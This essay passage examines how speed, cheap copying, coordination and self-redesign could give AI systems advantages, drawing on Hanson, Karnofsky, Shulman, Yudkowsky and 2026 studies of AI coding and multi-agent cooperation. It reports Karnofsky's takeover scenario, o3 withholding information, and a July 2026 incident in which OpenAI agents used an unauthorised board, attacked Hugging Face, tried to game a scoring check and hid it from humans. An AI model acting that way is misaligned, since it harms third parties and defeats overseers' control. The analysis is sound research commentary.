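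Similarly, a fast mind that had to wait a month for an experiment could spend the month thinking. At a million-fold speed-up, it would have more than 80,000 subjective years to reanalyse old results and plan the next experiment to settle as many questions as possible. How much this would help depends on the problem. People already wanted to run Gustafson's bigger jobs and knew how to run them, but nobody knows how much a physicist could learn from 80,000 years with the same data, though there must be a limit.

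Even the tenfold speedup could matter a great deal in a contest, because people also have to wait for experiments. Yudkowsky asked at what stage a machine would act faster than governments, which take weeks or months to react, and individuals, who take minutes or seconds. A machine that finishes a ten-month project in one month may be done before a government has decided how to respond.

### Faster coding and slower releases

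Software developers who use AI provide some evidence about what happens when one stage of a job speeds up much more than the others. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who started using an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI privately. They estimated separate effects for tools that complete a line of code, agents that a developer supervises and agents that work alone, then added the effects together.

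About five to seven months after adoption, the combined effect was about 17 times as many lines of code. Commits, the bundles of changes developers save as they work, rose by 180%. The number of projects rose by only 50%, and releases, the packaged versions of a program, by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, new apps became more common, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

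Part of the gap between commits and releases comes from the way Demirer and colleagues counted. Agents working alone couldn't publish releases, so they add to the 180% increase in commits but not to the 30% increase in releases. Without them, commits rose by about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases. A release may contain ten changes or a thousand, so 30% more releases could mean much more than 30% more software. But some of the gain in commits may not be due to AI. Developers who adopted Docker, a packaging tool without AI, made 23% more commits afterwards, perhaps because people tend to take up new tools when they are about to be busy.

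Demirer and colleagues explained the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If code became unlimited while human effort at the next stage stayed fixed, output would still have a ceiling. In one version of the model, the ceiling has the same form as Amdahl's, 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the weight of the automated work, so a weight of 0.9 gives a ceiling of 10. But their estimates implied that extra code was a poor substitute for human effort, which lowers the ceiling to about 2.2. They acknowledged that holding human effort fixed is a simplification, since developers who spend less time typing can spend more time reviewing.

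*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied one company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for approval. The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, and compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI tools.

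The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, about 2.1 times as many. After adjusting for changes that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimated the gain associated with AI at about 1.5 times. They could not determine its size precisely, because developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them. They also regarded the company as an unusually favourable case because it did not limit spending on AI tools.

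The number of pull requests roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Automated reviews rose from about 19% to 84%. Late in the study, the company began letting AI approve some changes without waiting for a person.

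The 30% figure for releases and the doubling at this company are not reliable forecasts for a fast autonomous mind. In both studies people did much of the slow work, and a mind that wrote, checked and released its own programs would not have to wait for a reviewer. The company had already started to remove that wait. Neither study measured the effect of thinking speed alone. An agent that writes code while its user is asleep is as much an extra worker as a faster one, and the newer agents were also better programmers than the tools they replaced.

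The studies support the general point behind Amdahl's law, that speeding up one stage leaves people waiting at another. They offer much less evidence about which kinds of waiting a fast mind could get rid of. A policy change can remove a human review, but not the months it takes to build a telescope. The skipped reviews may also have caused problems that have yet to appear. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later had to undo, but they warned that this measure misses many defects and gives little indication of how hard the code will be to maintain.

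## What does a machine gain by being easy to copy?

Anyone with a trained program and enough computers can put many copies of it to work. A human contract lawyer, by contrast, takes about eighteen years to raise and several more to train, and somebody has to pay for food, housing and teachers. The next lawyer needs all of this again, because people can pass on what they know only by teaching it.

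A developer has to train a program only once, because every copy has all the skills of the original as soon as it starts running. Each copy then costs only hardware and electricity. Copying also prevents quality from falling as the number of workers grows. A firm that needs a thousand lawyers has to hire some who are worse than the best, but if it could copy its best lawyer, all thousand would be equally good.

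Hanson saw that easy copying changes which kinds of training are worth paying for. If no upload knew a trade, investors could lend one the money to learn it, and her copies' earnings would repay the loan, much as sales of a program repay the cost of writing it. Copying might also help with the mental exhaustion that Vinge expected in very long-lived minds. If uploads lost the ability to learn after a few hundred years of experience, people could save a backup soon after the training and start each new copy from it.

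### Hanson's contract lawyer

Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't feel strongly about having more people like her around. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her job, spouse and possessions, while the copy would start from scratch. She might agree if she thought the copy would find life worth living, which depends largely on what it could earn. If lawyers earn far more than the minimum she thinks a copy would need, the copy could even begin life in debt for its own brain and body and still be glad to exist.

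Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so wages fall. The original stops agreeing to new copies when the wage falls to the lowest income she would accept for a copy. But another upload may accept less, in which case copying continues.

In an invented example, human contract lawyers earn $100,000 a year, and an upload's hardware costs $10,000 a year. Three lawyers have uploaded. Ana would agree to be copied only if the copy earned at least $60,000 a year, Ben's minimum is $40,000, and Chloe's is $15,000.

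| Yearly wage | Who still agrees to more copies |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | Ana, Ben and Chloe |
| $50,000 | Ben and Chloe |
| $20,000 | Chloe |
| $15,000 | Nobody |

The wage settles near $15,000. Clients buy more legal work when it is cheaper, so there are more contract lawyers than before. But many of the humans have left the trade, and a large share of the lawyers now working are copies of Chloe.

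Most people would refuse to live as Chloe does, but that makes no difference because the people who refuse don't multiply. The argument does depend on competition, though. Hanson specified that there must be too many willing uploads for them to conspire to keep wages up, and he thought some families of copies might centralise the decision about how many copies to make. If Chloe were the only lawyer who had uploaded, her copies could agree to stop multiplying at $50,000 and would be much better off.

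Chloe's minimum is still above the $10,000 it costs to run her, and Hanson's reasoning suggests that this gap would narrow. Investors would look for capable people with lower minimums, because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Someone who accepted $11,000 would displace Chloe as she displaced Ben. But Hanson did not expect uploads to become as poor as possible. Families that made copies for the sake of having them would eventually own less than families that invested well, so he thought competition would remove only the spending that did not make uploads more productive.

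### Poor copies and rich families

At a wage of $15,000 a year, each copy of Chloe has $5,000 left after paying for her hardware. Suppose she saves $1,000 of it. One copy would need ten years of savings to run one extra copy for a year, but a million copies together save $1 billion a year, enough to start buying data centres. Once they own all their hardware, they keep the $10 billion a year they used to pay for it, minus the cost of power and repairs. All this assumes that the copies want to pool their money, which their common origin doesn't guarantee.

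In Hanson's scenario, a large part of the uploads' wages could go to whoever had lent them the money to buy their brains and bodies. He expected total wealth to rise while wages fell. Ordinary people who owned shares in the lending companies could stop working and still get richer. People who owned nothing but their ability to work would lose, and Hanson suggested taxing uploads and copies to compensate them.

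The case is simpler for an AI program with no minimum wage. Competition between owners can push the price of its work down towards the cost of running it, and the owners keep any income above that cost. They can't recover the cost of training if the price falls all the way, a problem Hanson also foresaw for uploads.

Easy copying also puts the copied mind at risk. Hanson warned that pirates who stole one copy of an upload might make millions more and torture them into working. He therefore expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid about security, and some to prefer physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in.

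### Why training hardware can run many copies

Developers train a large AI model by running it on a vast number of examples and adjusting it as they go. A language model processes far more text in a few months of training than anybody could read in a lifetime, so the hardware has to work many times faster than one reader. When training ends, the same chips can run many copies of the finished model, each at an ordinary reading pace.

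For illustration, suppose the training takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and one running copy needs 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. A year has about 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds, so the computing that trained the model could instead provide:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> / (10<sup>14</sup> × 3.16 × 10<sup>7</sup>) ≈ 158,000 copy-years

A copy-year is one copy running for one year. If the training took three months, the same machines could run about 630,000 copies at once for the next three months.

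The figure of 10<sup>14</sup> is an old estimate for a human-level mind, not a measurement of one. It comes from *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes. Karnofsky put it at about a tenth of the central estimate in a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which used comparisons with biology to forecast how much computing advanced AI would need. Using her central estimate of about 10<sup>15</sup> would cut the answer to about 15,800 copy-years. Hanson had also assumed 10<sup>15</sup> instructions a second for an upload at normal speed.

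The calculation leaves out memory. Each running copy needs memory for its own work in progress, and a machine can run out of it before it runs out of processing power. The calculation also assumes that a training run of the chosen size would produce a mind of human ability, which isn't guaranteed.

### Karnofsky's headcount argument

Karnofsky assumed a training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations, which gave him about 300 million copy-years. That is about 2,000 times the figure above, and the whole difference comes from the size of the training run. If running a mind takes the same amount of computation, the more computation its developers use to train it, the more copies they can run as soon as training ends.

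In a Cold Takes post, Karnofsky wanted to show that AI systems could defeat humanity without being any cleverer than people. He described Bostrom's cognitive superpowers, then set them aside and assumed only a system that could do whatever a person working remotely from a computer could do. Whoever trained the first such system could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. By his count, that was more than 1,000 times the staff of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

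This starting population could grow, because the copies could earn money to rent more hardware and could research ways to fit more copies onto the hardware they had. Karnofsky thought their numbers might quickly reach billions. He argued that if so many skilled workers set out together to disempower humanity, civilisation would be in trouble even if each of them was ordinary.

People could still switch off the servers. Karnofsky accepted that this would make things harder for the copies, but he thought a large population of them would probably find a way around it. They might pay or threaten people to rent property for them, or hide what they were doing on a company's own machines.

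The argument looks weaker with the smaller numbers. A force of 158,000 human-level workers is about the size of one very large company, and large companies don't threaten to overpower the rest of the world. Sotala's own 2012 estimate was smaller still, at about 12,000 copies. Karnofsky's answer for small numbers was that even a single AI could hack into enough servers to make a few copies and grow from there. But then nearly everything depends on how quickly the copies can get more hardware, and the machines left over from training matter much less.

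The hardware needed to run copies may be hard to get. Developers want their chips for training the next model and for serving customers, so the chips are unlikely to stand idle when a training run ends. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research organisation that tracks AI, reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Tokens are fragments of text that language models read and write, so people wanted to run models more than the available chips allowed.

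A chip shortage would also change the outcome of Hanson's argument. If copies of Chloe bid against other software for chips and the cost of her hardware rose from $10,000 to $20,000, a wage of $15,000 would no longer cover it. The copying would stop sooner, and chip owners would receive much of what clients paid.

### Thirty thousand agents at one company

AI companies already run many copies of their models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing figures on how much of its research is done by AI in September 2026, with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that around 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's most-used internal platform at any given time in August. Each agent is a running model with its own task, so starting another takes computing power but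 no new training.

Claude "led" 26% of the work, meaning it did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It was not fully autonomous in any area that Anthropic measured, so these agents were not 30,000 independent researchers.

The number of agents also doesn't measure how much research they add. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, which tests AI systems, pointed out that this did not mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of a researcher's job. He calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's effective output if the new code was as good as the old. That is a large assumption, since agents can easily write more lines than a job needs. Others at METR disagreed with him.

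People have to review some of this work, and copying the agents does not add reviewers. According to The Decoder, human code review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. Safety monitoring has a similar problem. Raj reported that the company's monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 agent transcripts a week for further review, and that about 50 of the most serious cases went to a person.

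### Sixty-four agents and one program

Bun, a tool for running and building JavaScript programs, shows more clearly what copies can do together. Jarred Sumner wrote the first version alone in a year, in the programming language Zig. In a July post for Bun (2026), he explained why he had since moved it to another language, Rust. Programmers using Zig must release most memory by hand, and mistakes had caused many leaks and crashes. Rust can release memory automatically. Sumner disclosed that Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, that he worked for Anthropic, and that he had used an unreleased version of Claude for much of the job.

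According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, when the work went too slowly, Sumner divided it among four groups of 16 Claudes, each group with its own working copy of the code. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, and every change went through two reviews intended to find faults. At that rate, one agent would have needed about four months.

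Translating a program is unusually easy to divide among agents, because the old program already defines what each part has to do. The parts still have to fit together, though. At first none of the new code compiled, and getting it to compile took about another 12 hours.

According to Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, Sumner said the whole rewrite took 11 days and cost $165,000 in Claude usage charges. The translation took only about two of those days, so by Amdahl's law the rewrite would still have taken about nine days with an unlimited number of translators. Making the 64 copies cost nothing, but running them and doing the rest of the work averaged $15,000 a day, which Lockwood thought was far more than many maintainers of free software could afford.

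The public release took much longer than the rewrite. Lockwood, a developer who suspected that the story was partly marketing, found on 27 July that there had been no new stable version for 11 weeks. Open pull requests from Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 over the previous 18 days. Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, counted more than 5,000 open pull requests in the project by about mid-August, after Sumner's team had missed several release dates.

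The new code did work. In *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own installation of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and concluded that the port was already running on millions of devices. The queue of pull requests shows that the agents were proposing changes faster than the project could accept or reject them. It doesn't prove that review caused the delay, because the team was also using the time to fix other problems and said in late July that the new version fixed more than 3,000 of them.

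The port is also a single case. To find out how progress depends on the number of agents, somebody would have to port the same program several times, with perhaps 8, 64 and 500 agents. Bun would probably make copying look better than it usually is, since few projects start with a complete working version of the intended product.

Some work can't be divided, so more copies can't speed it up. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* repeated two of the company's examples of things that more intelligence can't speed up, and both are also work of this kind: learning what a drug does over decades of use, and holding an election before the constitution allows it.

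### Copies that make the same mistakes

Suppose a program solves one in ten of the hard problems people give it. If each attempt at a problem has an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one of *n* copies solves it is 1 − 0.9<sup>*n*</sup>, which is about 65% for ten copies and more than 99% for fifty. But if the program solves the same tenth of the problems every time and fails on the rest because it lacks some necessary idea, fifty copies solve no more problems than one.

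Real copies probably fall somewhere in between, because they can start from different instructions and make different random choices. Even if one of fifty attempts is right, somebody has to recognise it. This is easy when a test can check the answer, as it often can with a program, but much harder with a legal strategy. Asking another copy to judge may not help, because it could share the writer's blind spot and approve the same mistakes.

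Hanson touched on this problem in 1994. He thought large families of copies might do badly in trades that reward creativity, because their members would think too alike. In contract law, he thought this sameness might be an advantage, especially for building a reputation, since a client happy with one copy would know what to expect from the others. But if one copy misread a standard clause, the others would probably have misread it too, in every contract they had drafted.

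## Would copies of one mind cooperate perfectly?

Chloe's copies could get rich by pooling their savings, but each would be better off if the others did the saving. Good had expected fast communication to let machines act as one. Sotala expected "perfect co-operation" because the minds might all want the same thing.

### Why people free ride

Sotala took his account of human cooperation problems from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued in 1965 that large groups of rational, selfish people find it hard to work together even towards a goal they share. The difficulty arises with public goods, which benefit everyone in a group, including those who didn't help provide them.

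Suppose 100 firms of equal size want a law that would help their industry, and every $10,000 spent on lobbying brings the industry $50,000. A firm that spends $10,000 gets back a hundredth of the benefit, $500, so it loses $9,500. If all 100 firms contribute, each gains $40,000. But a firm that stays out while the other 99 contribute gets $49,500 without spending anything. Each firm does better by not paying, whatever the others do, so nobody lobbies.

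Small groups have less trouble. If the industry had only four equal firms, each would get back $12,500 for every $10,000 it spent, so it would lobby even if the others didn't. A firm with half of a large industry would get back $25,000, so it would lobby too, and its small competitors would benefit without paying.

If every firm cared only about the profits of the whole industry, spending $10,000 to bring in $50,000 would be worthwhile for any of them, however many others there were, and nobody would need to check who had paid. Sotala suggested that designers might build minds with no self-interest, particularly if there were many copies and losing one did not threaten the overall purpose. Such minds would lose no resources to cheating or to systems for preventing it.

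### Shulman's superorganisms

Uploads would start with human self-interest, but competition might favour those with less of it. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. In a talk that January, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

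The sacrifice Shulman had in mind was mostly routine deletion. Someone could save Chloe's state when she was rested and alert, start a copy from it whenever an hour's work came in, and delete the copy afterward. He thought this might multiply output several times on short tasks, because no copy would work while tired or bored. But a copy who cared about her own future would try to escape.

Shulman thought some people already had views that would let them accept deletion. In a survey he cited, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly fewer thought you would die. Someone who thinks psychological similarity is what matters might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a day. Others might see deletion as death but accept it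 for a cause, as some soldiers do.

But the survey asked about a person's future self, and a copy facing deletion may leave behind only "copy-siblings", other copies of the same original. Shulman argued that copies might come to care about their siblings too. If Ana makes two copies and cares equally about both, she will probably get more of what she wants if they also care equally about each other. Even an upload who cares only about her own descendants therefore has a reason to train them to be less selfish than she is.

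Competition would then favor lineages that accept deletion. If such a lineage does twice as much legal work as Chloe on the same hardware, it can charge half as much and still cover its costs. Chloe's income then falls from $15,000 to $7,500, which no longer pays for her $10,000 of hardware. A superorganism could also keep its wages up by making fewer copies of itself, without needing a court to enforce the limit.

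Copies' values might still drift apart as they had different experiences. To counter this, Shulman proposed testing one saved state exhaustively, copying it as often as necessary, and replacing each copy with a fresh one after a short period of work. A government could staff an entire police force this way, with as many as one officer for every other resident. Shulman noted that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or make a tyranny permanent.

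### Hanson's reply

Shulman had built on Hanson's forecast of upload wages, but Hanson objected in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that restoring saved states would slow innovation. Copies that work on different tasks adapt to them, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. Returning Chloe to Monday's saved state every evening would keep her from becoming disloyal, but also from getting better at contract law.

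Shulman had allowed for saving a new state after a copy learned something useful. The new state keeps what the copy learned, but it may also preserve a change in values that came with the learning, so somebody has to test it. How much work this takes depends on whether a mind's values are separate from the rest of it. Hanson thought Shulman was picturing values as something like a small file that many minds could easily share, and he doubted that large minds work that way.

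Hanson also thought that property rights and contracts could provide most of the same benefits. Before being copied, an upload could agree that her copy would start with certain resources and stop running when it could no longer pay. He accepted that workers copied from the same highly trained upload could coordinate somewhat more easily, but saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilisation. He pointed out that even minds with identical values can coordinate poorly.

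### When the same goal is not a shared goal

Copying a mind doesn't guarantee perfect cooperation, whether that means the copies share a goal, share information, or act on a joint plan.

Suppose copies of Chloe run the 100 firms in the lobbying example, and each wants "my firm" to prosper. The same words describe each copy's goal, but "my firm" refers to a different firm for each. The calculation is therefore the same as before, and nobody lobbies. If each copy wanted to cure malaria instead, they would all want the same thing.

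Selfish copies might have another reason to cooperate, which some theorists call superrationality. If all 100 copies are in the same position and reason in exactly the same way, each can expect the others to do whatever she does. Then either everyone contributes and gains $40,000, or nobody contributes. This reasoning gets weaker as the copies' experiences diverge, because they can no longer be sure that they think alike.

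Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar question in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*. They told copies of a language model that the other players were running the same model, but gave them no way to communicate and asked each to maximise its own reward. The games included the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A score of 0 meant the worst such equilibrium in which equal players behave alike, and 1 meant the best joint result. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 0.47 to 0.60 in three kinds, including the prisoner's dilemma and a public goods game.

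People can also give copies conflicting assignments after making them. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes an experiment from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which three identical copies of Claude received contradictory tasks on a shared server. As the commentary's title indicates, the copies reached a truce but their users still lost, so the copies' cooperation with each other did not amount to cooperation with the people they worked for.

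### When sharing information costs nothing

Language models can fail to cooperate even when they are all given the same unselfish goal. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, divided 100 pieces of information among ten agents running the same model. Each agent always had two tasks, each requiring four pieces. Agents could request pieces they lacked and send pieces that others requested, at no cost and without losing their own copies. All ten had instructions to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

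A simple program that asked for every missing piece, answered every request and submitted every finished task completed 204 tasks in 20 rounds. The eight language models completed between 5.8% and 78.9% as many. To find out why, Yadav and colleagues also ran the game with either the requests or the replies automated. The figures for five of the models show how differently they failed:

| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Replies automated |
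|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost as well as the simple program when it didn't have to answer requests, so it could do the tasks. Yadav and colleagues concluded that it was withholding information, and they found explicit reasoning about doing so in the models' private notes. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, though an agent that really wanted to maximise the group's revenue wouldn't have needed one.

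The results for o3-mini are harder to interpret. It answered about 95% of requests in the ordinary game, but its performance collapsed when the system made the requests automatically. It may have struggled with the number of requests rather than deliberately withheld anything. All eight models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better. Still, GPT-4.1-mini shows that copies can perform terribly even with automated replies, because they are bad at the task.

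### Who does what?

Two copies of a repair robot arrive at a house where the roof and the boiler both need fixing. They share a goal and know the same facts, but if they reason identically, they will both climb onto the roof. Choosing at random would split them up half the time, but it works much less well for bigger groups. If ten copies choose at random among ten jobs, they cover all ten only about once in 2,750 attempts.

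Sinishaw and colleagues found this weakness in several of the smaller models they tested. In games that rewarded two players for making different choices, these models scored below −0.5, on a scale where −1 is the worst possible score. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna did well in these games too, so the problem is avoidable. In games between teams of two or three agents, the smaller models generally did poorly, and worse still when each agent had three options instead of two. The researchers left Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna out of the team games because of cost.

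Other experiments suggest that thinking alike helps agents when they need to match but hinders them when they need to differ. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), pairs of different language models gave the same answer 53% of the time when they were trying to match, compared with 31% for people. When they were trying to differ, they still matched 9% of the time, more often than people did, and copies of the same model matched even more often. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) found that using models from the same family improved coordination, but people still did better on one of the tasks.

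The repair robots could solve their problem with a rule such as "the robot with the lower serial number takes the roof". Sumner did much the same when he split the 64 Claudes that translated Bun into groups. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* noted that developers often handle coordination by writing specific roles into a system. Assigned roles work well when somebody understands the job before it starts. They are harder to use when the jobs change during the work, because the copies have to revise the plan and make sure they all have the same version.

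A shared memory might let copies make those revisions themselves, but models differ widely in whether they use one. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026), GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 of its simulated worlds, while one of Google's models coordinated in none. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini coordinated in about half of its worlds in one version of the experiment and a quarter in another.

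### The OpenAI agents of July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of computer security skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 used an unauthorised message board. In a report for METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Most of the activity came from a single internal model. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) attributed roughly 5% of the activity to another model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

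Each agent had its own assignment, and many were impossible. The agents were looking for a general way to get a passing score, which was a public good in Olson's sense because any agent could have used it once one had found it. Some experiments were also risky, because an agent that took part might fail its own assignment. Selfish agents would have waited for others to take the risk.

Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any free riding of this kind. Agents shared discoveries that did nothing for their own assignments, and some went ahead with the risky experiments. But they still cared about their own success. Agents that recruited volunteers looked for others with little budget left, who had less to lose. One volunteer tried to delay its experiment by two hours, until another agent pressed it to keep its promise. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment cancelled its own because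 it thought the risk to its assignment was too great.

The reasons for joining the attack were also mostly practical. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, while only 21 cited helping other agents or the group. Agents could have several reasons, and Wijk and colleagues did not check the classifications in detail.

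About 500 of the agents on the board never joined the attack, but many of them probably had no chance to. Of the 533 agents that were already active on the board before the attack began, more than 90% joined, so at most 53 of the non-joiners came from that group and roughly 450 came from outside it. Many of those 450 had probably stopped running before the attack or arrived too late, since a large share of the agents shut down at the same time early on 12 July. A few agents kept to their own assignments, and Wijk and colleagues found one that declined outright because it considered the attack malicious.

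The agents were willing to help each other but still coordinated poorly at times. They developed rules for claiming ownership of a piece of work, asking others to hold off and vetoing a plan. These rules sometimes worked well. When one owner went silent, a teammate announced a countdown, waited for objections and took over, and the owner later thanked the teammate. But another agent allowed only about 40 seconds for a veto before going ahead. Agents also duplicated each other's work, overwrote shared files and in one case posted under another agent's name by mistake.

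The agents did seem unusually good at understanding each other. They often made sense of short messages that Wijk and colleagues would have expected to need more context. This may be because the sender and the reader were copies of the same model. Sotala had predicted this advantage in 2012, arguing that minds with similar concepts should misunderstand each other less.

The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the test would check how they had reached their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to get around this check, which, according to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI had not implemented.

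This was an accident, not an experiment, so it can't show how much of the cooperation came from the agents being copies. An OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had been trained to collaborate in some situations, which might explain the cooperation. The 1,200 were also an unusual sample of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had started, since they were the ones that had found the board and chosen to use it.

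### Would it still beat a human organisation?

Minds that share an unselfish goal have no reason to cheat each other, so that part of their cooperation can fairly be called perfect. But a developer can't be sure that copying a mind will produce minds that share such a goal, and even minds that do would still have to find things out, tell each other and divide up the work.

Human organisations are imperfect too, but they limit selfishness by paying people to contribute and supervising them. If one employee in ten did nothing but check that the others weren't cheating, replacing everyone with trustworthy copies would free that tenth for other work and raise output by about 11%. That gain would be useful, but too small to let an organisation take over the world.

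The gain could be much larger where people can't enforce agreements. Shulman imagined two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but certain to lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. Those losses would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could make up for them with new copies once it had built more hardware, so it might be willing to attack. Its lack of concern for individual survival could also make its threats much more credible than a human government's.

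Copies might also cope better with growth. Sotala, again drawing on Olson, thought that human organisations become less efficient as they get larger and that small interest groups can divert them from their original goals. Copies with a stable shared goal would have no reason to form such groups. A larger group of copies would still have more to coordinate, because ten workers form 45 pairs who might get in each other's way and a thousand form 499,500. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a commentary on Anthropic's experiments, reported that groups of agents found work much easier when they could do it in parallel.

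No study has compared a large group of copies with a similar group of people on the same long project. The OpenAI agents organised themselves quickly, with 53 of them posting 1,188 messages in the first three hours. Wijk and colleagues thought the group reached some milestones that a single agent probably couldn't have. But the group didn't find the general solution it was looking for in the period studied, and the researchers couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped.

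The agents may have outdone people most clearly at keeping a secret. In about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases of an agent considering telling a human what was going on, and none did. If 700 people had spent a day or more breaking into a company together, at least one might well have called the police. Some of the agents, though, didn't think they could report it.

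## What does a machine gain by changing its own design?

A thousand copies of a mind start with the same abilities and blind spots, but a change to the design can give all of them abilities the original lacked. If the change also makes the mind better at design, the next change should be easier. Good expected this loop to produce intelligence far beyond the human level, but he didn't say how much each improvement would add to the next. Yudkowsky worked on that question for more than a decade, first as an engineering problem and later as an economic one.

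### Seed AI

In a November 1999 mailing-list post, Yudkowsky described a seed AI as one that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its architecture. Source code is a program in the form that programmers read and write. The AI would keep redesigning itself until it reached the limits of its hardware or became clever enough to invent nanotechnology.

Over the next two years Yudkowsky turned the idea into a research programme. He published *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, a paper on building a general intelligence that could modify itself, and followed it with *General Intelligence and Seed AI* in 2001. In *The Plan to Singularity*, which he last revised that April, he assumed that a seed AI was the way to create a smarter-than-human mind.

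The first steps in Yudkowsky's *Milestones for GISAI* (2001) were much more modest. The AI's parts would work in isolation, and then work together to produce one thought, with the designers arranging every step in advance. Yudkowsky also expected self-improvement to be a smaller part of the job than the name "seed AI" suggests. In *Re: AI:This is how we do it* (2002), a mailing list reply, he guessed that general intelligence would take 80% of the effort, self-improvement 10%, and making the AI friendly the remaining 10%.

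*Levels of Organization* explains why nobody could rely on self-improvement to turn an unintelligent program into an intelligent one. Yudkowsky thought a weak AI would understand only small parts of itself, and its programmers would have to tell it what counted as an improvement. It might still do useful work on those parts, because it wouldn't get bored as people do.

He also explained why design should beat evolution once a competent designer existed. The genetic code has 64 three-letter "words", but they specify only 20 amino acids and a stop signal. Evolution can't give a spare word a new meaning, because that would ruin almost everything in the organism unless millions of other changes happened at once. Programmers routinely make such coordinated changes.

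### Ten advantages of minds in general

The third part of *Levels of Organization* contains the earliest systematic inventory of advantages among these texts. Yudkowsky presented it as a list of what minds in general might have over human minds, so that readers could judge separately whether any AI project would get that far. These are his ten entries:

| Entry as printed | What it means |
|---|---|
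| New sensory modalities | Senses that people lack, such as one for computer code |
| Blending-over of deliberative and automatic processes | Running routine thoughts at high speed, or building a search program into intuition |
| Better support for introspective perception and manipulation | Watching and adjusting its own attention, memory and practice of skills |
| The ability to add and absorb new hardware | Getting a bigger brain by buying or renting computers |
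| Agglomerativity | Sharing thoughts, memories and skills directly with other minds |
| Hardware that has different, but still powerful, advantages | Very precise calculation, lossless storage and a full record of its own operations |
| Massive serialism: Different 'limiting speed' for simple cognitive processes | Taking simple steps in order much faster than neurons can |
| Freedom from evolutionary misoptimizations | Having no drives that helped human ancestors but now get in the way, such as a taste for chocolate |
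| Everything evolution just didn't think of | Designs that evolution couldn't reach by small, useful steps |
| Recursive self-enhancement | Improvements that make it better at improving itself |

Copying, on which Hanson had built his scenario, has no entry of its own. Yudkowsky thought that a project might never choose to divide its hardware among several AIs. He argued that people work in groups because nobody can build one big human, and that the advantage six humans have over one human is much smaller than the advantage one human has over six chimpanzees.

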